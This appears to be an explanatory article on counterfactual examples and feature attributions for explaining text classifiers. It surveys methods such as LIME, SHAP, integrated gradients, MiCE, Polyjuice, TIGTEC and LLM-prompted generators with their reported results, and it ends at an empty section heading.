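# Counterfactual examples for probing text classifiers and supplementing feature attributions

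## What are counterfactual examples, feature attributions and decision boundaries?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret individually. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain a single prediction without describing the whole network.

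Counterfactual examples and feature attributions are two common ways to explain a classifier's prediction. A counterfactual example is a realistic edited version of the input, and running the classifier on it shows how the edit affects the prediction. A feature attribution gives each part of the original input, usually each word, a score for its influence on the prediction.

### A classifier and its boundary

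A text classifier is a function that takes a text $x$ and returns a probability for each class. The predicted class, written $\hat{y}(x)$, is the one with the highest probability. Sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable from unfavourable text, often has two classes, in which case the prediction is "positive" whenever the positive class has a probability above 0.5.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a system for generating edited sentences, uses the example "It is great for kids". A sentiment classifier labels this sentence positive. Changing a word raises or lowers the probability of that label, and some changes push it below 0.5. The decision boundary is the border in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes. An analyst can approach it in arbitrarily small steps when the inputs are numerical, such as income. Text changes only in discrete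 steps, because no sentence lies halfway between "great" and "scary". In practice, an analyst locates the boundary by finding two similar texts with different predictions.

### Edits, flips and changed labels

The sentence could be edited to "It is great for adults", "It is scary for kids", "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". The literature uses the word "counterfactual" in three ways, so whether each edit counts as one depends on the author.

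Wu and colleagues use "counterfactual example" for any realistic edit, whether or not it changes the classifier's prediction. Many other authors reserve the term for edits that change the predicted class, which can be called "prediction-flipping counterfactuals" to avoid ambiguity. A third usage covers edits that change the correct label, the one a competent human reader would assign, regardless of the model's prediction. A contrast set consists mainly of edits of this third kind. It is a group of small edits to a test example that researchers use to test a model near that example.

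The distinction matters because a flip is not in itself an error. If the classifier got the original sentence right, an edit can turn out in four ways:

| | Prediction stays positive | Prediction turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays positive ("It is great for adults") | Correct | Error |
| Correct label turns negative ("It is not great for kids") | Error | Correct |

In Wu and colleagues' example, the classifier still predicts positive for both "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one". Both predictions are mistakes, and a search restricted to counterfactuals that flip the prediction would never return them. In the opposite mistake, the prediction changes but the correct label does not. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), describes such an input as an adversarial example.

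Someone must know the right label to tell errors from correct behaviour. When Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to label machine-generated edits, 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, kept the original label.

Researchers also judge edits by a few shared criteria. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists validity (the edit changes the prediction as intended), closeness to the original, and fluency. The flip rate is the share of edits that are valid, and minimality is how little of the original text an edit changes. The edits may come from a person or from an editor, a model that rewrites an input to produce counterfactual examples.

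### Three tasks

Sentiment analysis is the simplest of the three tasks used in most experiments in this field. A standard dataset for it is SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The usual dataset is SNLI. Wang and colleagues give the premise "A child is creating sculptures" with the hypothesis "A child is painting on canvas", which is a contradiction. Changing the premise to "A child is making something" makes the correct label neutral, since the child may or may not be painting. Because NLI has three classes and two texts, anyone looking for a counterfactual must specify which class they want, rather than just "a different prediction", and which text they are willing to edit.

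In duplicate-question detection, the classifier also takes a pair of texts, and it predicts whether two questions ask the same thing. One pair that Wu and colleagues analysed, from the QQP dataset, is "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?". Their classifier labelled the pair as duplicates with 98.2% confidence.

### Where counterfactual explanation came from

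The idea began with text, in Martens and Provost's 2011 working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, which addressed how to explain decisions about documents when the vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of words or more. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, the journal version, defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the document changes the predicted class. Martens and Provost's main case was a classifier that screens web pages for firms that do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech. A publisher whose page it blocks will want to know why. For one page, the explanation was that removing "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" would change the class from adult to non-adult. "Welcome" fits the list because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their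 age.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to automated decisions in general, with European data protection law in mind. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns something to act on or contest without needing to know how the model works. Wachter and colleagues described Martens and Provost's work as the only earlier machine-learning research with the same interest in changing a classifier's output, but pointed out that deleting words does not carry over easily to quantities like income, or even to adding words.

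The psychological case came from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why an event P happened usually want to know why P happened instead of some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. They also expect one or two causes, not the complete list. A companion piece, *Explainable AI* (2017), adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer, because one needs only the difference between the two cases, not all the causes of P. A prediction-flipping counterfactual fits this pattern closely because it supplies the foil, and the edit is the difference between the two cases.

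### The closest input with a different prediction

Most formal definitions turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, one looks for the text $c$ that solves

$$\min_{c}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(c) = y',$$

where $y'$ is a class other than the original prediction and $d$ is some measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues use a softer version for models that return a numerical score $f$:

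$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $y'$ is the desired score. The first term penalises distance from that score, and the second penalises distance from the original input. One solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function $d$. Wachter and colleagues give an example using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had an average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average predicted grade. They looked for the closest input that would make the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the result was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. When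 they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the result for the same student and network was an average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

Measuring distance is even harder for text, because text has no natural unit to rescale. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Counted in words, "It is not great for kids" and "It is scary for kids" are each one edit away from "It is great for kids". Counted in characters, the first is four edits away and the second is five. Replacing "great" with "excellent" takes more character edits than either, though it barely changes the meaning.

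Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, search only among deletions and compare the lists of words present before and after, so a text with fewer deletions counts as closer to the original. This measure is sensible for deletions, but it would treat "A dog is embraced by the woman" and "A woman is embraced by the dog" as the same text because it ignores word order. Wu and colleagues report both Levenshtein distance and the number of changes to the sentence's grammatical tree.

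No fact settles which of these is right. The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophical work on counterfactual statements. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible worlds, and they recommend offering several different counterfactuals instead of a single closest one.

They also warn that a small change to an input doesn't guarantee a realistic example. Image researchers had already found that imperceptible changes to a photograph can flip a classifier's prediction. Mathematically, such a change solves the same minimisation problem as a counterfactual, but the altered image seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. This is why the definition of a counterfactual example requires the edited text to be "realistic", meaning that somebody might plausibly have written it.

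### Scoring the words

Feature attributions start from the unedited sentence. Below, $f(x)$ is the probability of the class being explained, and $n$ is the number of words in the sentence.

The simplest method is leave-one-out masking. Masking means deleting a word or replacing it with a blank token, and the score of word $i$ is the resulting drop:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. The question behind this score is how much the probability would fall if this word went missing and all the others stayed. It has a known blind spot. In "a great, wonderful film", either adjective may be enough for a positive prediction, so removing one at a time changes little and both can score close to zero.

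LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes words in random combinations. It represents each partial sentence as a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, one entry per word, so that "It great kids" becomes $(1,0,1,0,1)$. The method runs the classifier on many such partial texts $z$ and fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

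The weight $\pi_x$ gives partial texts more influence the closer they are to the original. For text, $D$ is cosine distance, which compares two texts by the words they contain, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ caps the number of words with non-zero weight. Each word's score is its coefficient in $w$, which is how much the word's presence adds, on average, across partly deleted versions of this sentence.

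Such scores can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary of its behavior there.

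SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $F$ as the set of all words and $f(S)$ as the output when only the words in $S$ are known, word $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

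The score is the average change in output when word $i$ is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the words one by one. For a word in "It is great for kids", the sum has 16 terms, one for each subset $S$ of the other four words. The term where $S$ contains all four is the leave-one-out difference, which has a weight of one fifth.

A two-word example with invented numbers shows how leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ. Suppose the positive probability is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.8 with "not bad". Leave-one-out gives "not" 0.7 and "bad" 0.4. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of −0.1 (when it comes first) and 0.7 (when it comes second), which is 0.3. For "bad" the two changes are −0.4 and 0.4, so its Shapley value is zero, even though removing it from "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4.

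The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.1, while the Shapley scores add up to 0.3, the full distance from 0.5 to 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they call the starting point, the expected output with no features known, the base value. They show that, for a given way of representing missing words, Shapley scores are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy, give absent features zero, and never lower a word's score when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

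A sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so implementations approximate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, one such approximation, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the solution recovers the Shapley values. In theory, SHAP handles words that are "not known" by averaging over what they might have been, but Wu and colleagues observe that popular packages simply mask them. A sentence with masked words is usually out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the texts on which the model was trained.

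Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deletes nothing. Neural networks convert each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

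$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat-function example this yields 1, as it should. The index $i$ stands for a single number in an embedding, and adding up the values for all of a word's numbers gives the word's score. This score measures how much of the change in output comes through that word as the input moves from the baseline to the full sentence. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. Using 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximates the integral to within 5%. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge doesn't correspond to any valid text.

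More than one attribution method can satisfy attractive axioms, and these methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, considered the choice between the two somewhat subjective. They claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable variables alike, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since proved uniqueness under four revised sets of axioms, within a restricted class of methods.

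None of these scores directly shows whether removing a feature would change the predicted class. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) use a toy model that adds 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for three features and answers yes when the total is at least 0.5. With all three features present, removing the first flips the answer. Removing only the second leaves the total at 0.5, so the answer stays the same even though that feature contributed to the total. Removing the second and third together flips it. On real tabular data about income and credit, Mothilal and colleagues found that attribution and counterfactual methods often identified different features as most important.

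### Faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation can misdescribe the model or fail to inform its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's prediction. Simulatability is how well a person or program can predict the model's output on an input, given an explanation.

Part of checking a prediction-flipping counterfactual is easy, since it only requires running the classifier on the edited text and seeing whether the class changes. A changed class shows that this particular edit matters, but not that the unedited features are irrelevant. In the law-school data, for example, the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues computed using one distance measure always changed the race of black students and never that of white students. The network's output depended on race, but someone who looked only at the white students' explanations would have found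 no sign of it.

Attributions are harder to check because the true scores are unknown. An obvious test is to remove the top-scoring features and see whether the output falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the output may fall only because the network never saw such damaged inputs in training. They found no experiment that could separate this effect from a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Madsen and colleagues surveyed the language literature and found little agreement on how to measure the faithfulness of attributions.

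An experimenter tests simulatability by showing people a prediction with its explanation and asking what the model will do on a new input. Someone who learns that "great" has a high score in "It is great for kids" will probably expect the model to label "It is scary for kids" negative, but the classifier that Wu and colleagues describe does not. Some researchers save time by replacing the human with a program. Madsen and colleagues consider this a poor substitute that leads to over-optimistic results, because the hard part is informing people.

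## How are counterfactual texts generated?

A counterfactual is the closest text with a different prediction, but this definition doesn't provide a way to find one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 300,000 variants that differ in one word and about 40 billion that differ in two, which is too many to run the classifier on.

The first methods only deleted words. Later methods use a language model to write replacements. Some of these models use information about the classifier, such as its gradients or its predictions on candidate edits, while others use only the text. This difference affects which classifier errors the edits can reveal.

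### Deleting words until the class flips

Martens and Provost searched for their minimal sets of words with an algorithm called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification). An exhaustive search, which tries removing each word, then every pair, then every triple, and so on, takes too long. Ramon and colleagues timed one on a user whom a model had classified as "male" based on 34 watched films (a list of films has the same form as a list of words). The smallest explanation contained six films, and finding it took 117 minutes because 34 films yield about 1.7 million sets of six or fewer.

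SEDC also starts by removing each word on its own and rerunning the classifier. If one removal flips the class, the search stops. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class and removes it together with each remaining word in turn. It keeps extending whichever set of words has moved the score furthest so far, until the class flips or the search reaches a limit.

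For a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word, SEDC always finds the smallest possible set, because removing the words with the largest weights first crosses the threshold in the fewest removals. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear classifiers. If no single removal changes the score, as can happen with "a great, wonderful film", SEDC continues from an arbitrary word. Ramon and colleagues found that a few bad choices like this could use up the 50 rounds they allowed.

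They therefore tried using an attribution method to set the order in which words are removed. LIME-C removes words in descending order of LIME score until the class flips, and SHAP-C does the same with SHAP scores. Across 13 datasets with nonlinear models, SEDC found an explanation of at most 30 features for 88.5% of cases, LIME-C for 91.8% and SHAP-C for 89.3%. Most failures were on behavioural data such as Facebook likes, where SEDC succeeded in 70.3% of cases and LIME-C in 92.7%. On the three text datasets, every method succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, the median explanation had one or two words, and SEDC was the fastest.

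The text classifiers in that comparison were support vector machines that used only word frequencies. Grammar and word order do not affect such models, so deleting words does no harm. But for a neural network that processes whole sentences, a sentence with missing words may be out-of-distribution. Deletion also cannot turn "It is great for kids" into "It is scary for kids".

### Masking words and refilling them

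In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) built an editor that writes new words to change a model's prediction to a chosen class. They wanted explanations that depend on the foil, the alternative answer the model didn't give. For example, if a model answers "the drawer" to the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit explains why the model rejected one alternative but not the other.

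MiCE works in two stages. The first trains the editor, a version of T5, which is a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in a text. For each word in a training text, MiCE computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the word's embedding and sums the absolute values to get an importance score. It then masks the highest-scoring 20% to 55% of the words, puts the class label in front of the text, and trains T5 to restore the masked words. T5 thus learns which words fit a given label and context.

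In the second stage, MiCE edits the text to be explained by masking its important words and putting the desired class in front instead of the original one. T5 then fills the gaps with words that suit the desired class. To keep the edit small, MiCE runs a binary search over the share of words to mask. It begins halfway between 0% and 55% and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. It then masks fewer words if one of these samples flips the prediction and more if none does, testing four levels in all. If a round ends without a flip, the three candidates with the highest probability of the desired class go on to the next round, for at most three rounds.

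Ross and colleagues judged the results by flip rate, minimality and fluency. Most later work has adopted these criteria in some form. They computed minimality as the word-level Levenshtein distance divided by the number of words in the original. For fluency, they masked each word of a text in turn, measured how badly an ordinary T5 model predicted it, and divided the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A ratio of 1 means the edited text is as predictable as the original.

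On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction while changing 17.3% of the words on average, with a fluency ratio of 0.98. It flipped 99.2% of predictions about the topic of newsgroup posts while changing 26.1% of the words. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped 91.5% of predictions while changing 33.1% of the words. MiCE took 15 seconds to edit a review of average length, about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

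MiCE's flips came mostly from its search, while training the editor mostly made the edits smaller. With an untrained editor, MiCE still flipped 99.5% of the reviews but changed 36.0% of the words. Training the editor with randomly chosen gaps instead of important ones reduced the share of words changed to 25.7%. Leaving the class label out of either training or search raised it back above 32%.

### Replacing one word at a time

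MiCE can rewrite long stretches, and T5 may fill a gap with text of a different length and meaning. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, preferred to replace single words. TIGTEC ranks the words by importance, using either SHAP or the attention weights inside the classifier, and masks each of the top four in turn. A masked language model proposes the 50 likeliest replacements for each. TIGTEC then computes a cost for every resulting text $c$:

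$$\text{cost}(c) = -\bigl(p(y' \mid c) - \alpha\, d(x, c)\bigr), \qquad d(x,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(e_x, e_c)\bigr).$$

Here $p(y' \mid c)$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class. The embeddings $e_x$ and $e_c$ represent the whole texts and lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. Bhan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which gives closeness less weight than progress towards the desired class.

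For each masked word, the search keeps the four best-scoring texts. A text counts as a counterfactual if the classifier assigns it to the desired class by a set margin (a probability of at least 0.65 when there are two classes). The others go into a queue, and the next round starts from the best-scoring text in the queue, so the search can return later to a branch that scored poorly at first.

The choice of which words to mask matters. When TIGTEC masked random words, it changed 9.4% of the text on average and succeeded 92.0% of the time. When it used attention to choose the words, it changed 4.2% and succeeded 96.2% of the time. Using SHAP gave nearly the same results.

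TIGTEC can also return several counterfactuals for one text, which raises the question of how different they are from each other. Bhan and colleagues measure diversity as the determinant of a matrix with entries

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, this equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 at the maximum distance of 1. For sets of three, TIGTEC scored 0.019 with attention and a fine-tuned language model, and 0.075 with SHAP and an off-the-shelf one. Polyjuice scored highest, at 0.088, but its success rate with three edits per text was only 29.6%. A generator can easily inflate this measure by straying far from the original text, because its edits will then usually be far from each other too.

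### Editing without the classifier

Unlike MiCE and TIGTEC, Polyjuice generates counterfactual texts without using a classifier. Wu and colleagues wanted a general-purpose editor that produces many kinds of realistic changes, regardless of the resulting prediction.

The editor is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences from several existing datasets. Each training prompt contains the original sentence, a control code that names the type of change, and a copy of the second sentence with blanks. The model learns to fill the blanks. With the code for negation, "It is great for kids" might become "It is not great for kids". Other codes change a quantity, insert a phrase, or swap two parts of the sentence, so that "A dog is embraced by the woman" becomes "A woman is embraced by the dog".

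Each sentence pair yields several prompts whose blanks cover more or less of the changed region, so 186,451 pairs gave 657,144 prompts. This lets users choose how much to specify. To see how a classifier responds to different audiences, for example, a user can write "It is great for ___" and let the model fill in the blank. A user with no particular hypothesis can supply only the sentence, and Polyjuice selects the code and the position of the blanks. A filter then removes edits that are much less probable than the original under GPT-2, since these tend to be ungrammatical or nonsensical.

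Polyjuice learns types of edit rather than the labels of a task. Wu and colleagues used the same trained generator for sentiment analysis, NLI and duplicate-question detection, whereas MiCE has to train a new editor for each task. Bhan and colleagues object that Polyjuice depends on paired training sentences, which do not exist for every classification problem. This matters most for tasks whose texts look unlike the training pairs.

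### Comparing the methods

Bhan and colleagues ran four generators on 1,000 IMDB reviews of at most 100 words. Their fluency measure uses perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Bigr),$$

with the probabilities from GPT-2. Roughly speaking, a perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The last column divides the perplexity of the edited text by that of the original.

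| Method | Flip rate | Words changed | Similarity of meaning | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 1.09 |
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 1.35 |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% | 1.47 |
| TIGTEC (attention) | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% | 1.25 |

CLOSS also replaces one word at a time. It takes candidate words from a masked language model and chooses among them using gradients and Shapley values. Its edits were the smallest and least fluent, while Polyjuice's were the largest and most fluent. The comparison somewhat favours TIGTEC, since Bhan and colleagues tuned its nine settings on IMDB and used the closest of three attempts for both TIGTEC and Polyjuice.

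In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five generators, none of them their own, on a BERT classifier. They used 1,000 examples each from SST-2 and QNLI. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. HotFlip comes from research on adversarial attacks and uses gradients to pick replacement words from the entire vocabulary, even if the result reads oddly. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4-Turbo. Its naive version asks only for a counterfactual, while its guided version first asks the model to name the important words. Similarity in this table is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance.

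| Method | Uses the classifier's gradients | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | Yes | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | No | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | No | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
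| FIZLE-guided | No | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

On sentiment, GPT-4-Turbo did well without access to the classifier. Anyone who knows English can guess which words make a review positive, and a good sentiment classifier mostly relies on the same words. On QNLI, the flip rate of both FIZLE versions fell by more than half, while the two gradient-based methods improved. McAleese and Keane conclude that on some datasets, one cannot reliably tell which words affect the classifier's prediction without access to its internals. Such access does not guarantee success, however, since HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients but flipped fewer sentiment predictions than FIZLE.

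The flip rate also doesn't measure whether a flip was correct. CLOSS flipped 99% of the predictions on QNLI by changing about 5% of each input, but some of these edits may be adversarial examples, in which the sentence still answers the question. None of the three measures would detect this, because none uses the correct label of the edited text.

Polyjuice's low scores also call for caution, because many machine-generated edits in Wu and colleagues' labelling study kept their original label, and a perfect classifier would not change its prediction on those. McAleese and Keane used the negation code on SST-2, which should change the label more often, but on QNLI they left the choice of code to Polyjuice. It often returned only a question there, so they had to reattach the answer sentence.

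### Telling a language model which words matter

McAleese and Keane recommended combining gradients with large language models, and several groups have since tried this. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found one reason not to let the language model choose the words itself. When they ran guided FIZLE on the news dataset AG News with Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, 64.5% of cases had words in the model's list of important words that were not in the article.

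ZeroCF prompts a language model to write a counterfactual, using words picked by an attribution method. A BERT classifier first predicts the text's class, and then LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or a plain gradient scores each word's importance to that prediction. The prompt contains the text, the predicted class and the top-scoring words.

The second method, FitCF, adds worked examples to the prompt. It groups the dataset into clusters of similar texts, takes the texts nearest to the centre of each cluster, and runs ZeroCF on them. It then uses the BERT classifier to check the results and discards those that do not change the predicted label. The remaining counterfactuals, ten for AG News and eight for SST-2, go into the prompt as demonstrations, along with the important words of the new text.

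With Llama3-8B, FitCF reached flip rates between 99.8% and 100% on SST-2. The hardest combination was AG News with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, where FIZLE flipped 21.5%, ZeroCF between 16.7% and 25.0% depending on the attribution method, and FitCF between 39.0% and 77.0%. ZeroCF sometimes did better than FitCF, although Wang and colleagues describe FitCF as consistently better. With Qwen2.5-32B and SHAP on SST-2, for example, ZeroCF flipped 93.0% and FitCF 89.5%.

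The words come from attributions for the BERT classifier, but the language model that wrote the edit also decides whether the label has flipped. A flip rate of 100% therefore means that Llama3-8B labelled all of its own edited texts differently, which is closer to a model editing inputs for its own classifications than to an explanation of BERT.

The flip rate depended mostly on the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of demonstrations on AG News with Qwen2.5-72B, the flip rate fell to between 13.5% and 18.0%. Leaving out the important words lowered it by 35.5 percentage points with the plain gradient, but by less than five with each of the other three attribution methods.

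The same experiments gave some evidence that more faithful attributions lead to better counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues ranked the four attribution methods on comprehensiveness (how far removing the top words lowers the output), sufficiency (how well the top words alone preserve the output) and agreement with leave-one-out scores. They then compared each ranking with the methods' ranking by the quality of FitCF's counterfactuals. On AG News, the sufficiency ranking matched the quality ranking exactly. On SST-2, the other two rankings matched it more closely than sufficiency did.

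This is weak evidence, because four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways. Two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time, and Wang and colleagues compared several pairs. The measure that matched also differed between the datasets. It is also unclear which attributions are most faithful, since LIME and SHAP did best in the correlation analysis, but Wang and colleagues name LIME and integrated gradients in their conclusion.

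Their results also show a problem with perplexity as a measure of fluency. The original SST-2 sentences, which people wrote, have a perplexity of about 310, while FitCF's edits with Llama3-8B have a perplexity of about 150 to 160. By the usual rule that lower is better, the edits would count as more natural than the human writing. The language model probably replaced quirky phrases with common ones, which is a departure from the original. The ratio that Ross and colleagues used avoids this problem if the goal is a ratio of 1 rather than the lowest possible value.

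### Checking the flip and trying again

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using the classifier. In classifier-guided generation, the prompt lists the top 25% of words by gradient, much as in ZeroCF. In classifier-guided validation, the language model writes several candidates without that list, five for a film review and ten for an NLI pair. The classifier labels the candidates, and the method returns the one closest to the original among those whose label flipped. Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods with BERT classifiers, which also decided whether an edit counted as a flip.

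| Flip rate | IMDB: Llama-3.1 | IMDB: GPT-4o-mini | SNLI: Llama-3.1 | SNLI: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 93% | 94% | 45% | 50% |
| Important words | 94% | 97% | 40% | 44% |
| Validation | 99% | 99% | 84% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 99% | 73% | 63% |

On SNLI, the list of important words made results worse, both on its own and combined with validation. The models did use the list, changing 70% to 75% of the important words with it and between none and 40% without it. But changing an important word doesn't help if the replacement means the same thing. In one failed attempt to turn an entailment into a neutral pair, Llama-2 changed "A young man standing outside a laundromat" to "A young man stands outside a laundromat", which still entails that a man is standing. A more basic problem is that the words that support the current label need not be the ones to change to reach a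 different label.

Validation worked much better and required no training of the editor. Llama-3.1 with validation flipped nearly as many SNLI predictions as MiCE, which flipped 85% in the same test, and it changed fewer tokens on average (3.7 versus 5.6). With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of one, it flipped 87%.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, replaced independent attempts with successive ones. Their method, iFlip, prompts a language model for a counterfactual and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier predicts the target class, iFlip returns the text. If not, the language model receives its failed attempt with feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that an attribution method scored highly, a critique written by the language model, or a combination of these.

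Across three language models and three datasets, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% and lowered similarity of meaning by 4.95% on average, relative to three earlier methods. The loss of similarity was larger in some cases. On AG News with LLaMA3.3-70B, iFlip with combined feedback flipped 97.5% of predictions at a similarity of 0.46, while Naive FIZLE flipped 41.6% at 0.71. Changing the topic of a news article seems to require rewriting much of it. SNLI remained difficult, with a best flip rate of 66% for edits to the premise.

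The feedback itself had a modest effect. With the smallest model, OLMo2-7B, iFlip flipped 74.2% of AG News predictions when it tried again without feedback. Pointing to randomly chosen words raised this to 79.4%, and pointing to the words that SHAP ranked highest raised it to 80.2%. For SNLI premises, random words did better than SHAP, with a flip rate of 67.2% compared with 58.7%. Averaged over the attribution methods and datasets, naming the most important words instead of the least important ones increased the flip rate by about 1% and made the edits 11% smaller.

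Stopping at the first success mattered more, because later revisions sometimes reversed the flip when Wang and colleagues let iFlip continue. They also asked three people to rate ten AG News counterfactuals from each of three methods on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, iFlip scored 5.13, naive FIZLE 2.93 and the important-words method of Nguyen and colleagues 2.67. The gap is large, but three raters and ten articles are too few to generalize much to other texts.

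In both studies, the biggest gains came from running the classifier on several attempts and keeping one that worked. Attributions helped word-by-word editors such as TIGTEC much more than they helped large language models, which tend to rephrase whole sentences regardless of which words the prompt lists.

### Edits that fail to flip the prediction

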